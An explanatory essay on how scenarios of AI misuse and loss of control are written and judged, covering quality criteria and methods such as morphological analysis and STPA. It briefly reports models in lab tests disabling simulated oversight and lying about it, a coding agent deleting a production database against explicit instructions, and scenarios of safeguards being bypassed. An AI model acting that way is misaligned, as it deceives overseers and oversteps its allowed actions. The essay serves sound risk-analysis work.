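# Judging the quality of scenarios about AI misuse and loss of control

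## Scenarios, forecasts and the criteria for judging them

A scenario describes how a future situation could come about, including its causes, assumptions and consequences. Herman Kahn, a strategist who worked for the RAND Corporation, borrowed the word from theatre and film in the 1960s for his stories about how a nuclear war might unfold. The oil company Shell later made scenarios a business planning tool, and intelligence services now train analysts to write them. Scenarios are most in demand for subjects where forecasters have few past cases to count, such as misuse of AI systems and loss of control over them.

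Scenarios about AI misuse and loss of control vary in quality. Readers usually have to judge a scenario before they can know whether its events will happen, so researchers have proposed criteria that readers can apply as soon as it is published. Several of the terms used in this literature have more than one meaning, especially "scenario".

### The parts of a scenario

Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, found more agreement about what a scenario is than decades of complaints from writers on the future suggest. They searched the literature on scenario planning since 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", got 405 hits, kept 77 usable definitions and counted the words in them. In the composite they drew from the count, a scenario lies in the future, concerns forces outside its users' control, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a narrative, and belongs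 to a set of alternatives that differ in some way that matters.

That composite definition is awkward for anyone who wants to grade scenarios. About a third of the terms that Spaniol and Rowland counted (129 of 378) describe a good scenario, one that is plausible, consistent and properly told. If plausibility is part of the definition, an implausible scenario isn't a scenario, so no scenario can get a low mark for plausibility. It seems better to leave those qualities out of the definition and assess them when grading.

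A scenario still needs some minimum of detail. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, searched 130 works for scenarios of loss of control and counted only passages with "causal detail". A passage qualified if it narrated the events leading up to the outcome, or if it gave an abstract but highly detailed argument about how an AI system could bring the outcome about.

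The following invented example involves AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight.

> Utilities let AI agents run their electricity grids to save money. Engineers stop checking the agents' decisions. The developers trained the agents to keep reported outages low, so in a heatwave the agents cut off districts whose meters do not report outages. The staff who could take over have left. The outages last nine days, and hospitals move patients.

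The drivers are the forces and conditions that cause events: the savings, the lapse in checking, the heatwave and the departure of the staff. An assumption is something the story takes as given, such as the developers' choice of reported rather than actual outages as the target. The outcome is nine days without power in some districts. The movement of patients is a second-order effect, meaning a consequence of the outcome, and it could have further consequences if the receiving hospitals fill up.

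A less detailed version of the same story, "AI runs the grid and there are blackouts," would probably fail the causal-detail test because it has an outcome and something like a driver but nothing to connect them.

### Forecasts, threat models and staged tests

A forecast is a claim about what will happen by a given date, preferably with a probability. "There is a 2% chance that an AI-run grid leaves a city without power for a week before 2031" is a forecast (the number is made up). Unlike the grid scenario, it contains no story. The scenario gives no probability, so a reader could accept every step in it as possible and still put the chance of the whole at one in ten thousand. Kees van der Heijden, whom Spaniol and Rowland quote, says the difference is that people arrive at scenarios by causal rather than probabilistic thinking.

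Intelligence analysts learn scenario writing and forecasting separately. Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, in *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, cite a review of 75 analytic techniques in which no technique meant mainly for generating scenarios was also meant mainly for prediction. But when Wicke and colleagues asked students for scenarios but not forecasts, at least one student still included 17 forecasts in a first scenario. "The cuts last nine days" is also worded like a forecast, but someone who writes it in a scenario isn't claiming that it will happen.

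The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines threat modelling as a process for identifying vulnerabilities in an AI model or system and anticipating how it could cause harm, through misuse or otherwise. For the grid, a threat model might be a list: the outage figures miss meters that send no data, no human approves a disconnection, and nobody on shift can run the grid by hand. Unlike the events in a scenario, these entries need no order or dates. A scenario writer can turn some of them into a course of events by adding a trigger, such as a heatwave.

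AI researchers also use "scenario" for a situation they stage to watch how a model behaves. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. Such a test is an experiment in the present, and other researchers can repeat it and count the results. Those results can support an assumption inside a scenario, such as that a model might switch off its monitor. The support is weaker if the model can tell that it is in a test, and Bengio and colleagues also reproduce reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model that raises this possibility.

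### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system, as when a criminal gang uses a model to break into a hospital's network. Bengio and colleagues call this malicious use. They define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

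The 2025 edition said "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether a scenario counts as loss of control if recovery is possible but very expensive. The new wording, "extremely costly", makes clear that it does, although the glossary of the 2026 edition still has the old phrase.

The term "loss of control" is often used more loosely. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. According to Stix and colleagues, loss of control in this sense has arguably happened already. A coding system once wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, which was a failure to direct it reliably. Regaining control was simple, so the incident falls outside the narrower definition.

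Misuse and loss of control can also overlap. A person might deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control, and Bengio and colleagues list malicious intent among the possible motives.

The grid story isn't misuse, because nobody in it means any harm. Whether it is loss of control is less clear. The agents don't hide anything or resist shutdown, but they pursue a target that poorly represents what people wanted (goal misspecification), and nobody is left who can step in. This is close to what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, where over-reliance on AI undermines human control. Their chapter on loss of control deals with the active kind, in which a system works to undermine oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates adversarial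 cases, in which an AI system intentionally works against human control, from accidental ones with structural causes. The grid story is accidental under his scheme, since his examples include long overdependence on AI that makes people lose control over infrastructure.

As the story stands, a sceptic could still fairly object that people who get their grid back after nine days never lost control of it in the strict sense. The story is an example of loss of control only if we assume that those nine days, and the work of taking the grid back, are ruinously expensive.

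Stix and colleagues deal with such borderline cases by treating loss of control as a matter of degree, measured by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the system from doing more damage and to halt the process it has already set off. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

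They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This is an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion of damage. The grid story gives no damage figure, so it could fall on either side of the line.

The scheme is rough. Of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios that Stix and colleagues found, only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate the damage, and they used the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity. The 12 points therefore lie along a diagonal, and the second axis adds no information. The least damaging of the 12 comes to about $30 billion, so none is a deviation. The degrees also don't exactly match the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Deviations fall outside it, and strict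 loss of control doesn't cover every case in which control is "impossible" to regain, because, as Gruetzemacher notes, people could lose control permanently and survive in a marginal position.

### Judging a scenario by its own qualities

Anyone can score a forecast once its date has passed. A common measure is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 10% chance would score 0.01 if it didn't happen and 0.81 if it did. Scenarios about AI misuse and loss of control can't be scored this way, because a scenario doesn't state a probability and most of the events in question have no result yet.

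Waiting to see whether a scenario comes true wouldn't help much in judging its quality. Scenario writers usually produce sets of alternatives, knowing that most won't happen. If four scenarios describe incompatible ways of running the grid in 2035, at least three will not come true. A scenario can also fail to come true because it led people to prevent the outcome it described. For example, a utility might keep its engineers after reading a scenario in which the grid runs without them.

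Scoring scenarios by whether they come true would even favour the worse text, because any blackout on an AI-run grid would confirm the thin version. The full version comes true only if the blackout also involves the heatwave, the silent meters, the missing staff and the nine days.

So judges look at the scenario itself, and what they look for depends partly on what they want scenarios for. Intuitive logics, the most widespread school of scenario planning, measures rigour by plausibility. Spaniol and Rowland describe two rival schools, one that works from preferred futures and another that works from probable ones.

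### The criteria

Research on how to tell a good scenario from a bad one "is not prolific", in the words of Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*. The usual starting point is a review of 15 studies by Amer, Daim and Jetter (2013). As Wicke and colleagues report it, the studies used seven criteria, here from the most to the least popular:

1. plausibility
2. consistency or coherence
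3. relevance or pertinence
4. creativity or novelty
5. completeness
6. transparency
7. importance

A criterion's popularity here means only how often researchers used it, and is not evidence that scenarios which meet it are more useful to a forecaster. Other researchers have added to the list. Some penalise redundancy, and Nowack, Endrikat and Guenther (2011) want scenarios to be credible, transferable and legitimate in the eyes of their users.

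Wicke and colleagues kept five criteria and marked each scenario high, medium or low on every one.

| Criterion | What the judge looks at |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Drivers, outcomes, assumptions and background information |
| Relevance | The social, economic, legal and political context, and past history |
| Plausibility | The links between drivers, assumptions and outcomes |
| Coherence | The logical flow of the argument |
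| Transparency | Second- and third-order effects |

They kept only variables that coders could apply consistently, which may be why creativity is missing. Curnin and colleagues include creativity in the method they designed for crisis management. They also checked with scholars and practitioners how closely raters agree.

Relevance has the simplest rule of the five. The judge counts contexts and rates three or more as high, two as medium, and fewer as low. The grid story arguably has two, an economic context (the cost savings) and a medical one (the hospitals). Adding a sentence about the energy regulator would raise its rating to high, even if the regulator had no effect on events.

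The scale measures less than two of its labels, transparency and plausibility, imply. Transparency ordinarily includes whether a reader can see how the author reached the scenario, which a list of second-order effects doesn't establish. A scenario is plausible if there is good reason to think it could happen, but the scale gives credit for stating the links clearly. The grid story could clearly state every link between meters, agents and power cuts and still rest on a mistake about how utilities count outages.

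## How scenarios of AI misuse and loss of control are generated

Some scenario writers start with the first event and work forward. Others use a structured scenario method, a procedure with fixed steps that other people can repeat. Most of the general methods come from business planning and intelligence analysis. They start with a question and a list of factors that might matter, and differ in how people then use the list. Researchers on AI risk have borrowed some of these methods and adapted another from safety engineering.

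### Techniques that begin with a list

In 2015, before the United Kingdom's referendum on leaving the European Union, Dhami and Önkal, who study judgement and forecasting, applied three techniques taught to intelligence analysts to one question. They asked what leaving in 2017 would mean for the country by 2020.

In individual brainstorming, the analyst writes down the question, lists whatever comes to mind, sorts the items under headings on a mind map, and numbers them by importance within each heading. The list in the worked example includes the loss of free trade and the price of chorizo. Under the political heading, regained sovereignty ranked first of ten items, and a collapse of the EU that ends in a world war or a Russian invasion ranked last.

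An analyst can do all this alone with a sheet of paper. But the steps produce only a ranked list, which doesn't include causes, so whoever writes the scenarios has to work out unaided how one item leads to another. The forty students in the refugee experiment by Wicke and colleagues had training in brainstorming, and each wrote three to six scenarios.

In the cone of plausibility method, the analyst picks a few drivers, writes down an assumption about how each will develop, and combines the assumptions into a baseline scenario. The analyst then changes some of the assumptions to create alternative scenarios, and adds a wildcard, an unlikely event with large effects. In Dhami and Önkal's example, the baseline is that trade with the EU becomes more expensive, trade with other countries makes up for some of the loss, and the economy weakens a little. One alternative has a free trade deal with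 the EU and stronger ties elsewhere. The wildcard is that Scotland leaves the UK with its oil and rejoins the EU.

Every scenario in the cone departs from the baseline, so the scenarios depend heavily on which baseline the analyst chooses. For the grid, an analyst might start by assuming that engineers keep checking the agents' decisions, then drop that assumption and reach something like the grid story. The analyst can do this only if the assumption was written down.

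*Cone of Plausibility*, a guide from the Alberta government design team Alberta CoLab, recommends two to ten people and 30 to 60 minutes or more for the exercise. A group can use as many uncertainties as it thinks necessary, though the results depend on what its members know and believe. In the guide, the group develops its scenarios first, then uses the cone mainly to plot how far each one lies from the probable future. Dhami and Önkal treat the cone as a way to generate the scenarios.

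The simple scenarios technique uses a table instead of the cone. The analyst lists influences on the question, cuts the list to a few drivers, and marks how each driver turns out in a best case, a worst case, a baseline and perhaps one extra scenario. Part of the table for the grid might look like this:

| Driver | Best case | Baseline | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings from using agents | + | + | + |
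| Checks on the agents' decisions | + | − | − |
| Staff who can take over | + | + | − |

The analyst then deletes or rewords drivers that don't distinguish the scenarios. Savings have a plus in every column here, so that row should be deleted or changed to something like "what the utility does with the savings". Dhami and Önkal had the same problem with immigration and changed that driver to "effect of low immigration". After that, the analyst writes a story for each column and chooses data to watch, such as trade figures, that would show which story is happening.

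Önkal and Dhami, in *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, value the technique because people can learn it quickly and use it alone or in groups. Best, middle and worst cases are also the usual set, according to *Scenario forecasting*, part of OTexts' online forecasting textbook. One drawback is that these labels decide how good or bad a scenario is before anyone has written it. In a worst-case column, people tend to give every driver a minus, whether or not those things would go wrong together.

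All three techniques take little time. Dhami and Önkal gave students 25 minutes of training and 75 minutes to write. They also warn that the techniques depend on analysts who have expertise across domains and can think laterally and objectively. That requirement is hard to meet for scenarios about AI. The grid story, for example, requires knowing what a meter does when the power fails and how developers train agents, and the same person probably doesn't know both.

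### Two-by-two matrices and combinations of parameters

Intuitive logics is a technique for groups. The version that facilitators commonly teach has eight stages:

1. Agree on the question and the period.
2. List driving forces, first individually and then together.
3. Cluster the forces that seem to affect one another.
4. Describe two extreme but possible outcomes for each cluster.
5. Rank the clusters by their impact on the question and by how uncertain they are.
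6. Choose two clusters with high impact and high uncertainty, and cross their outcomes in a two-by-two matrix.
7. Sketch the conditions in each of the four cells.
8. Write a storyline for each cell.

The group makes most of its judgements at stages 5 and 6, where it may reduce a dozen clusters to two. If a group working on the power grid picks "can staff take over?" and "do the agents run one utility or many?", all four scenarios will be about those two questions. The heatwave and the choice of reported outages as the agents' target will be background at best. According to FoAM's *scenario methods*, a collection of notes by a network of futures researchers and artists, the matrix reliably produces four scenarios about alternative outcomes for one issue at one scale.

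Morphological analysis can handle more than two uncertainties. The analyst lists parameters, gives each a few possible values and generates every combination of one value per parameter. For the grid, the parameters might be the agents' target (reported or actual outages), the weather (normal or a heatwave) and the staff who can take over (a full team, one shift or nobody). The grid story is one of the 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. In others, the agents have the right target but nobody can take over, which a writer who started from the faulty target might never consider.

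The combinations of factors are not yet scenarios, because they have no order of events and no causes. There are also soon far too many of them, so users have to discard the contradictory ones and merge the rest. *Quality Key Figures for Developing Future Scenarios*, a paper on a closely related technique, finds that expertise is necessary for choosing the factors, assessing how they relate, and merging the raw scenarios into a few finished ones. Generating the combinations is the only step that doesn't depend on who does it.

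### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

From August 2024 to April 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, combined morphological analysis with expert consultation to write scenarios about advanced AI. The team first listed parameters that could change major policy decisions. It counted 25, although the published tables contain 22. It then kept nine that seemed fairly independent of one another and were neither too early nor too late in the chain of causes. It dropped public backlash against AI as too early and job loss as too late.

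Each of the nine became a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold, or whether guardrails in closed models and biological design tools are enough to prevent large-scale misuse. Nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers, while all 25 would have had more than 33 million.

The team next looked at pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The four exclusions it describes remove 302 combinations, which would leave 210 if there were no others. The team then sorted the remainder into ten main narratives by discussing which differences mattered for policy. On that count, the exclusions reduced the number by a factor of about 2.5, and discussion reduced it by a further factor of 21.

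The team excluded some scenarios largely for reasons other than plausibility. For example, it left out scenarios in which powerful open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) exist without large-scale misuse. It thought these scenarios were plausible, but it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the set small. That seems reasonable for a policy exercise, but it means that how often powerful open models lead to misuse in the finished scenarios partly reflects this exclusion.

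The team also dropped futures with neither automated AI research nor a reliable way to align very capable systems with their developers' goals, reasoning that misalignment matters less when AI is less capable. Taken literally, this rule excludes the grid story, in which agents of ordinary ability do damage because people depend on them.

Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government then commented on drafts, in writing and in online discussions. The team didn't invite people with direct industry affiliations. The team had assumed that an AI arms race between the United States and China would lead to acute conflict, but reviewers described a long standoff between rivals as another possibility, so the team wrote both endings.

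The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. The Centre arranges them by whether automated research makes AI capabilities grow rapidly or progress levels off, and by whether a single actor dominates development or several compete. These two variables have only four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must share one. The variables help readers navigate the set, but they don't show how the Centre developed the scenarios.

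The team wrote each scenario year by year, and scenarios with the same early history share their text up to the event where they diverge. The team added numbers afterwards, choosing growth rates that fit the stories. The largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in the fastest. A graph of these rates makes the scenarios easier to compare, but it is not independent evidence for any of them.

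### Collecting scenarios that already exist

Stix and colleagues took the scenarios for their study of loss of control from existing works instead of writing their own. They applied three filters to 130 works, which left the 12 scenarios on their chart. The first filter was the test for causal detail. The second was whether a scenario met at least one of four definitions of loss of control, since most of the works never used the term. The third was whether its outcome was concrete enough to estimate the economic damage.

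For about half of the 12 scenarios, they found an existing damage estimate for the same or a very similar event. For the others, they made a rough calculation, with assumptions about scale or location where the text was vague. They assumed the United States when no location was given. The grid story would pass the first two filters because the four definitions include the EU's code of practice, which is broadly worded. It could pass the third if they assumed how many homes lost power.

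The severity and persistence axes of the chart are logarithmic and run from 0, for damage of $1, to 100, for damage of $550 trillion:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Each tenfold increase in damage adds about 6.8 points, so the least damaging of the 12, at about $30 billion, scores 71 out of 100. A reader who judges damage by the distances on the chart will badly underestimate the differences in damage.

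The damage filter also affects which kinds of scenario are included. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, more than in any other category. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this number is probably distorted, because the cost of extinction is unusually easy to calculate. Two scenarios involve critical infrastructure, two involve engineered pandemics, and war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and human manipulation have one each. The researchers left out gradual human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method. The proportions reflect which scenarios people have written down in a form that allows a cost estimate, so they don't measure risk.

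The scenarios were sorted by outcome because most had several mechanisms, often cascading, that couldn't be separated consistently. Sorting by outcome makes sense for charting damage, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know how loss of control would start.

### Working back from unsafe control actions

Safety engineers often have the opposite problem. They know what they want to prevent and need to find out how it could happen. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for doing this that comes from safety-critical industries. It is based on a theory in which a controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a machine, keeps a process within safe bounds by issuing commands and receiving feedback. According to the theory, accidents happen when that control is inadequate.

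In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) chose STPA for AI partly because older methods look for a broken component. An AI system can cause a hazard while working exactly as its developers trained it to, as the agents in the grid story do.

The method has four steps, here with the grid as an example.

1. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent, the boundary of the system and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. A loss might be days without power. A hazard might be that agents can disconnect a district and nobody can reverse it.
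2. They draw the control structure. Engineers direct the agents, the agents operate the switches, and the meters send back data.
3. They take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: nobody takes the action when it is necessary; someone takes it when it does harm; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or goes on too long. "Engineers take manual control too late" is an unsafe control action.
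4. They work back to explanations, called loss scenarios. The controller may have chosen badly despite correct feedback, or because the feedback was late or wrong. The right command may never have taken effect. Or it may have arrived, and the process responded in an unexpected way.

For the grid, the second explanation leads straight to the silent meters. The engineers took over late because their screens showed no outage.

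Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an imaginary AI company that lets an AI agent work on its own code. They defined six losses and eight hazards. Their control structure had three controllers with a total of seven control actions, from which they derived 22 unsafe control actions. A language model then wrote about 250 loss scenarios, roughly 11 for each unsafe action, covering all four kinds of explanation for every action. The researchers report that the scenarios were independently verified.

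The 250 scenarios were too specific to be useful for such a simple system, so a separate instance of the language model grouped them into types. Carlucci and colleagues report about 30 types, but their table lists 35. The researchers would have got different totals for the same system if they had split one control action into two or told the model to write more briefly, so neither 250 nor 35 is a count of the ways to lose control of an AI agent. They describe the results as candidates and warn that a model's help can skew which scenarios people consider.

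Analysts also use judgement earlier, when they decide where the system ends and who counts as a controller. Other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw a different structure and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues regard this as normal for such methods, which allow others to check the judgements but don't remove them. They had to build their structure from public documents, so it may omit controls that real companies have or include some that those companies don't.

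STPA is less suited to slow decline, in which no single action is clearly unsafe, so Carlucci and colleagues used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) for it. Analysts list the functions that people and machines perform, then ask what happens when several are laxer than usual at the same time but still within their normal range. On the grid, checks might get slightly shorter while alarm thresholds rise slightly and the weather gets hotter, though nobody would call any of this a failure. The researchers derived four patterns from six functions at the imaginary company. They discarded others, one because it was unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed and another because it was a matter of ordinary software quality management. FRAM is also limited because it assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards.

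Barrett and colleagues note that their work on STPA covers a simple control system in operation, and doesn't yet fully cover groups of AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or situations without a single controller. They also leave open whether STPA would work for AI that far exceeds human abilities. Many of the scenarios that worry people most involve at least one of these cases.

### Writing forward from the present

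*AI 2027*, which the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used a much simpler method. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and his co-authors wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the period after it, and continued until they reached an ending. They scrapped that draft and repeated the process. They later added a more hopeful ending that branches from the same story. Kokotajlo had already written one long timeline, *What 2026 looks like*, in 2021.

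Writers who take this route have to work out consequences that they could ignore if they only listed drivers. If a company in the story earns more in one period, the writers have to decide what it buys in the next. Research can inform some of these decisions. For example, *AI 2027* projects that training runs at the leading company will grow 3.4-fold a year, based on an analysis of how much computing power will be available.

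Writers use judgement throughout a story, because they choose one continuation at every step. If a story has ten periods and three believable continuations at the end of each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible stories, and the writers have written one or two. The discarded continuations are lost unless someone kept notes. Early choices also restrict later ones. For example, a story about the leading AI companies will probably never cover trouble at an electricity grid, however likely that may be.

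The Centre for Future Generations also wrote its scenarios forward in time, but it first fixed the main conditions of each one, so its writers knew roughly where the story had to go. Fixing the conditions first keeps the scenarios in a set distinct, but events may then happen because the plan requires them.

### Starting from a threat or an attacker

Some writers begin with a danger they have already identified. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wanted to test the US government's readiness for AI emergencies. They named a threat and described a plausible scenario for it, then asked how the government could detect it, how it could respond, and where the gaps were. The first two steps generate the scenario, and the other three use it.

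They did this for one loss-of-control threat and two misuse threats. In one misuse case, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's parameters, and in the other, people bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For the loss-of-control case, they listed variables that would affect the government's chances, such as the developer's incentives and officials' awareness of the danger. They also stated five assumptions before writing the scenarios, including that AI progress could accelerate rapidly once AI systems can do AI research. This procedure gives officials specific scenarios to rehearse, but it can't reveal threats that nobody has thought of.

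A misuse scenario is easier to build from parts because it involves someone with a goal. The writer needs an actor, an aim, a means, an obstacle and a target. For example, a criminal gang (actor) wants a ransom (aim) and uses an AI model (means) to get past the security staff (obstacle) of a hospital (target). Changing one part usually forces changes in others. If the actor is a foreign intelligence service, the aim may be to read the hospital's files unnoticed, so there would be no ransom demand.

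The writer can then divide the attack into stages and ask at each one what the AI system adds and what could stop the attacker. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published a quantitative model of this kind for cyber misuse. As Carlucci and colleagues summarise it, analysts break a threat scenario into steps, give each step a probability, and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate of risk. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how cyberattackers operate, and decades of records on real attacks help analysts estimate the probabilities.

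In an invented example, a gang gets into a hospital's network in 20% of its attempts, reaches the patient records in half of those cases, and locks the records before anyone notices in a tenth of the cases where it reaches them. An attempt then succeeds with a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. If an AI model doubles the gang's chance of getting in and changes nothing else, the probability of success rises to 2%. The calculation is only right if each figure is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded, because a gang skilled enough to get in may also be better than average at staying hidden.

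Carlucci and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't work for loss of control. There is no established list of steps to break such an event into, no catastrophic case has happened yet, and tests of what models are inclined to do are too immature to supply numbers. This is probably the main reason misuse scenarios can look so much more exact than loss-of-control scenarios. Cyberattacks have a long record that also covers much of an AI-assisted attack. The advantage is smaller for kinds of misuse without such a record.

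Analysts who take their stages from a catalogue of known attacks will tend to describe faster or cheaper versions of those attacks. An AI system might also allow an attack with stages that aren't in the catalogue, and analysts would need to add some brainstorming to find it.

The Centre for Future Generations took the opposite approach to a misuse story in "Decentralised mayhem", one of its ten endings. A research collective breaks the safeguards on an open-weight model, and criminals use the altered versions for a wave of ransomware attacks. The story has all five parts but doesn't follow any single attack from beginning to end. It is mostly about the aftermath: public protests, laws against publishing large models, and small firms that have to buy protection from AI companies. A staged model would describe the attack in much more detail and probably leave out the protests.

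### What each route tends to find and to miss

Nobody has used all these methods on the same AI question and compared the results. The grid story gives a rough idea of how the results would differ.

| Route | What its users would probably find | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming, cone of plausibility, simple scenarios | Whatever they already know about grids and AI agents | The silent meters, unless one of them knows about metering |
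| Intuitive logics | The importance of staff who can take over | Anything that isn't one of the two axes, such as the heatwave |
| Morphological analysis | Unfamiliar combinations, such as a good target and no staff | The order of events and the causes between them |
| Collecting published scenarios | Grid failures that someone has already described in detail | Everything unpublished, or too vague to price |
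| STPA | The silent meters and the late takeover | The savings, if the utility's finances lie outside the system boundary |
| Writing forward | The way savings lead to the departure of staff | Grid failures that aren't on the chosen path |
| Staged misuse model | Nothing, because nobody attacks the grid | The whole story |

STPA seems best for mechanisms and writing forward for incentives, so it would make sense to combine them. An analyst could write the story up to the point where the agents run the grid, then use STPA to find how that arrangement could fail. The analyst would still have to choose grids as a subject first, and a broad list or a set of combinations is better for that.

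Similar scenarios from different projects are weaker confirmation when the projects aren't independent, and the teams have often read one another's work. The Centre for Future Generations took early ideas for its parameters from *What 2026 looks like* and used projections from *AI 2027* as upper bounds for computing power. It also consulted Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, among other experts. The chart by Stix and colleagues includes a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, presumably *AI 2027*. If all three projects describe rapid automation of AI research, their agreement counts as closer to one independent opinion than to three.

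Cases in which misuse leads to loss of control get little attention in any of these methods. A staged misuse model would normally end when the attacker succeeds, so if the attacker's aim is a system that escapes oversight, the model would leave out what the system does after it escapes. STPA could perhaps cover both the misuse and the loss of control, since Barrett and colleagues note that it works for security as well as for accidents. The analysts would have to add the attacker to the control structure as another controller, with their own control actions, and then ask what happens when the system stops obeying the attacker as well.

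## Completeness of a scenario and of a set of scenarios

A single scenario is complete if it states all its parts, and a set is complete if it covers the ways in which the event could happen. One kind of completeness doesn't guarantee the other. The grid story could state every driver and assumption and still be the only scenario in its set, while a list of two hundred one-line threats could cover many possibilities but explain the causes of almost none.

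### The parts of one scenario

Wicke and colleagues rated a scenario's completeness as high if it described drivers and outcomes, showed some thought about assumptions and included relevant background. They rated it as medium if it described drivers and outcomes without assumptions or background, and as low if it included anything less, such as outcomes with no drivers.

The full grid story has drivers, an outcome and an assumption, but little background. For example, it leaves out how much of any real grid runs on software today. The rule doesn't cover a scenario with assumptions and no background, so one judge might rate the story high and another medium. The story rates medium on relevance, which depends only on how many contexts a scenario mentions.

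The thin version, "AI runs the grid and there are blackouts," rates low on relevance. It rates medium on completeness if the judge accepts "AI runs the grid" as a driver. A careful story that left out its assumptions and background would also rate medium on completeness, although the thin version doesn't explain how AI running the grid leads to blackouts.

The standard is also easy to meet. Students in the refugee experiment wrote 135 scenarios in sessions of less than two hours, and 56% of these rated high on completeness and only 3% low. For relevance, the figures were 60% and 3%. The students' median completeness ratings varied so little that Wicke and colleagues couldn't calculate whether they were related to the number of scenarios each student wrote. Such a scale won't help a judge much in choosing the best of several competent scenarios.

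The rule checks that each kind of part is present, not that the author has found all the parts of that kind, so a scenario with one driver passes as easily as one with six. A scenario can also pass but end too early. Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, wants analysts of nuclear plants to treat recovery from an accident, including how long each step takes, as seriously as damage to the reactor core. Leaving out recovery is a particular problem in scenarios of loss of control, because the definition depends on how costly it is to regain control. In the grid story, the outages last nine days, but we don't learn who ended them or how, so the story could rate high on completeness and still leave a reader unable to decide whether it describes loss of control.

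An author could keep adding parts to a scenario, but each added detail makes events less likely to match the whole scenario.

### A list with a line for everything else

The usual way to think about a complete set comes from nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk by three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario gets a line in a table with its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole table:

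R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here s is the scenario, p its probability and x the damage. Kaplan and Garrick prefer the table to the familiar "probability times consequence", because multiplying the two would equate a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Each line is a category ("pipe break", for instance, includes breaks of many sizes), and the categories shouldn't overlap.

On this definition, an analyst who forgets a scenario gets the risk wrong. Critics had raised this problem about the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US assessment of accidents at nuclear power plants. As Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase them, the real list of scenarios is infinite, so any finite analysis would leave the critics worried about scenarios nobody had thought of.

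Kaplan and Garrick accept that any list of scenarios leaves some out, but reply that this is equally true for any alternative to a reactor, so it isn't a reason to prefer either option. Their reply is weaker when one option is much more familiar than the other. Utilities have decades of experience with engineers running grids and very little with AI agents running them, so the missing scenarios probably matter more for the agents.

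Their other answer is to add a line, sₙ₊₁ with n = N, for all the scenarios that aren't on the list. The list is then complete by definition, and the critics' worry becomes a question about a number: what probability should the extra line have? There is always at least one piece of evidence about this. No scenario in the "other" category has happened yet, or the analysts would have given it a line of its own. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, says how much that is worth:

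p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

Here φ is the yearly rate of unlisted events, and E is the observation that none has happened in T years. If such events occur at random and φ is constant, p(E | φ) = e^(−φT).

Suppose an analyst thinks that unlisted failures of AI-run grids happen either once in ten years or once in a hundred, and considers both rates equally likely. After ten years without such a failure, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to 29%. After one year, it drops only to 48%. Experience with AI systems is usually short, and developers replace the systems so often that a year without failures with one model is weak evidence about the next. The analyst's estimate therefore stays close to the initial guess.

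The calculation also doesn't estimate how much damage unlisted events would do. A record with few or no such events can only put an upper limit on their estimated frequency.

### Too many combinations to list

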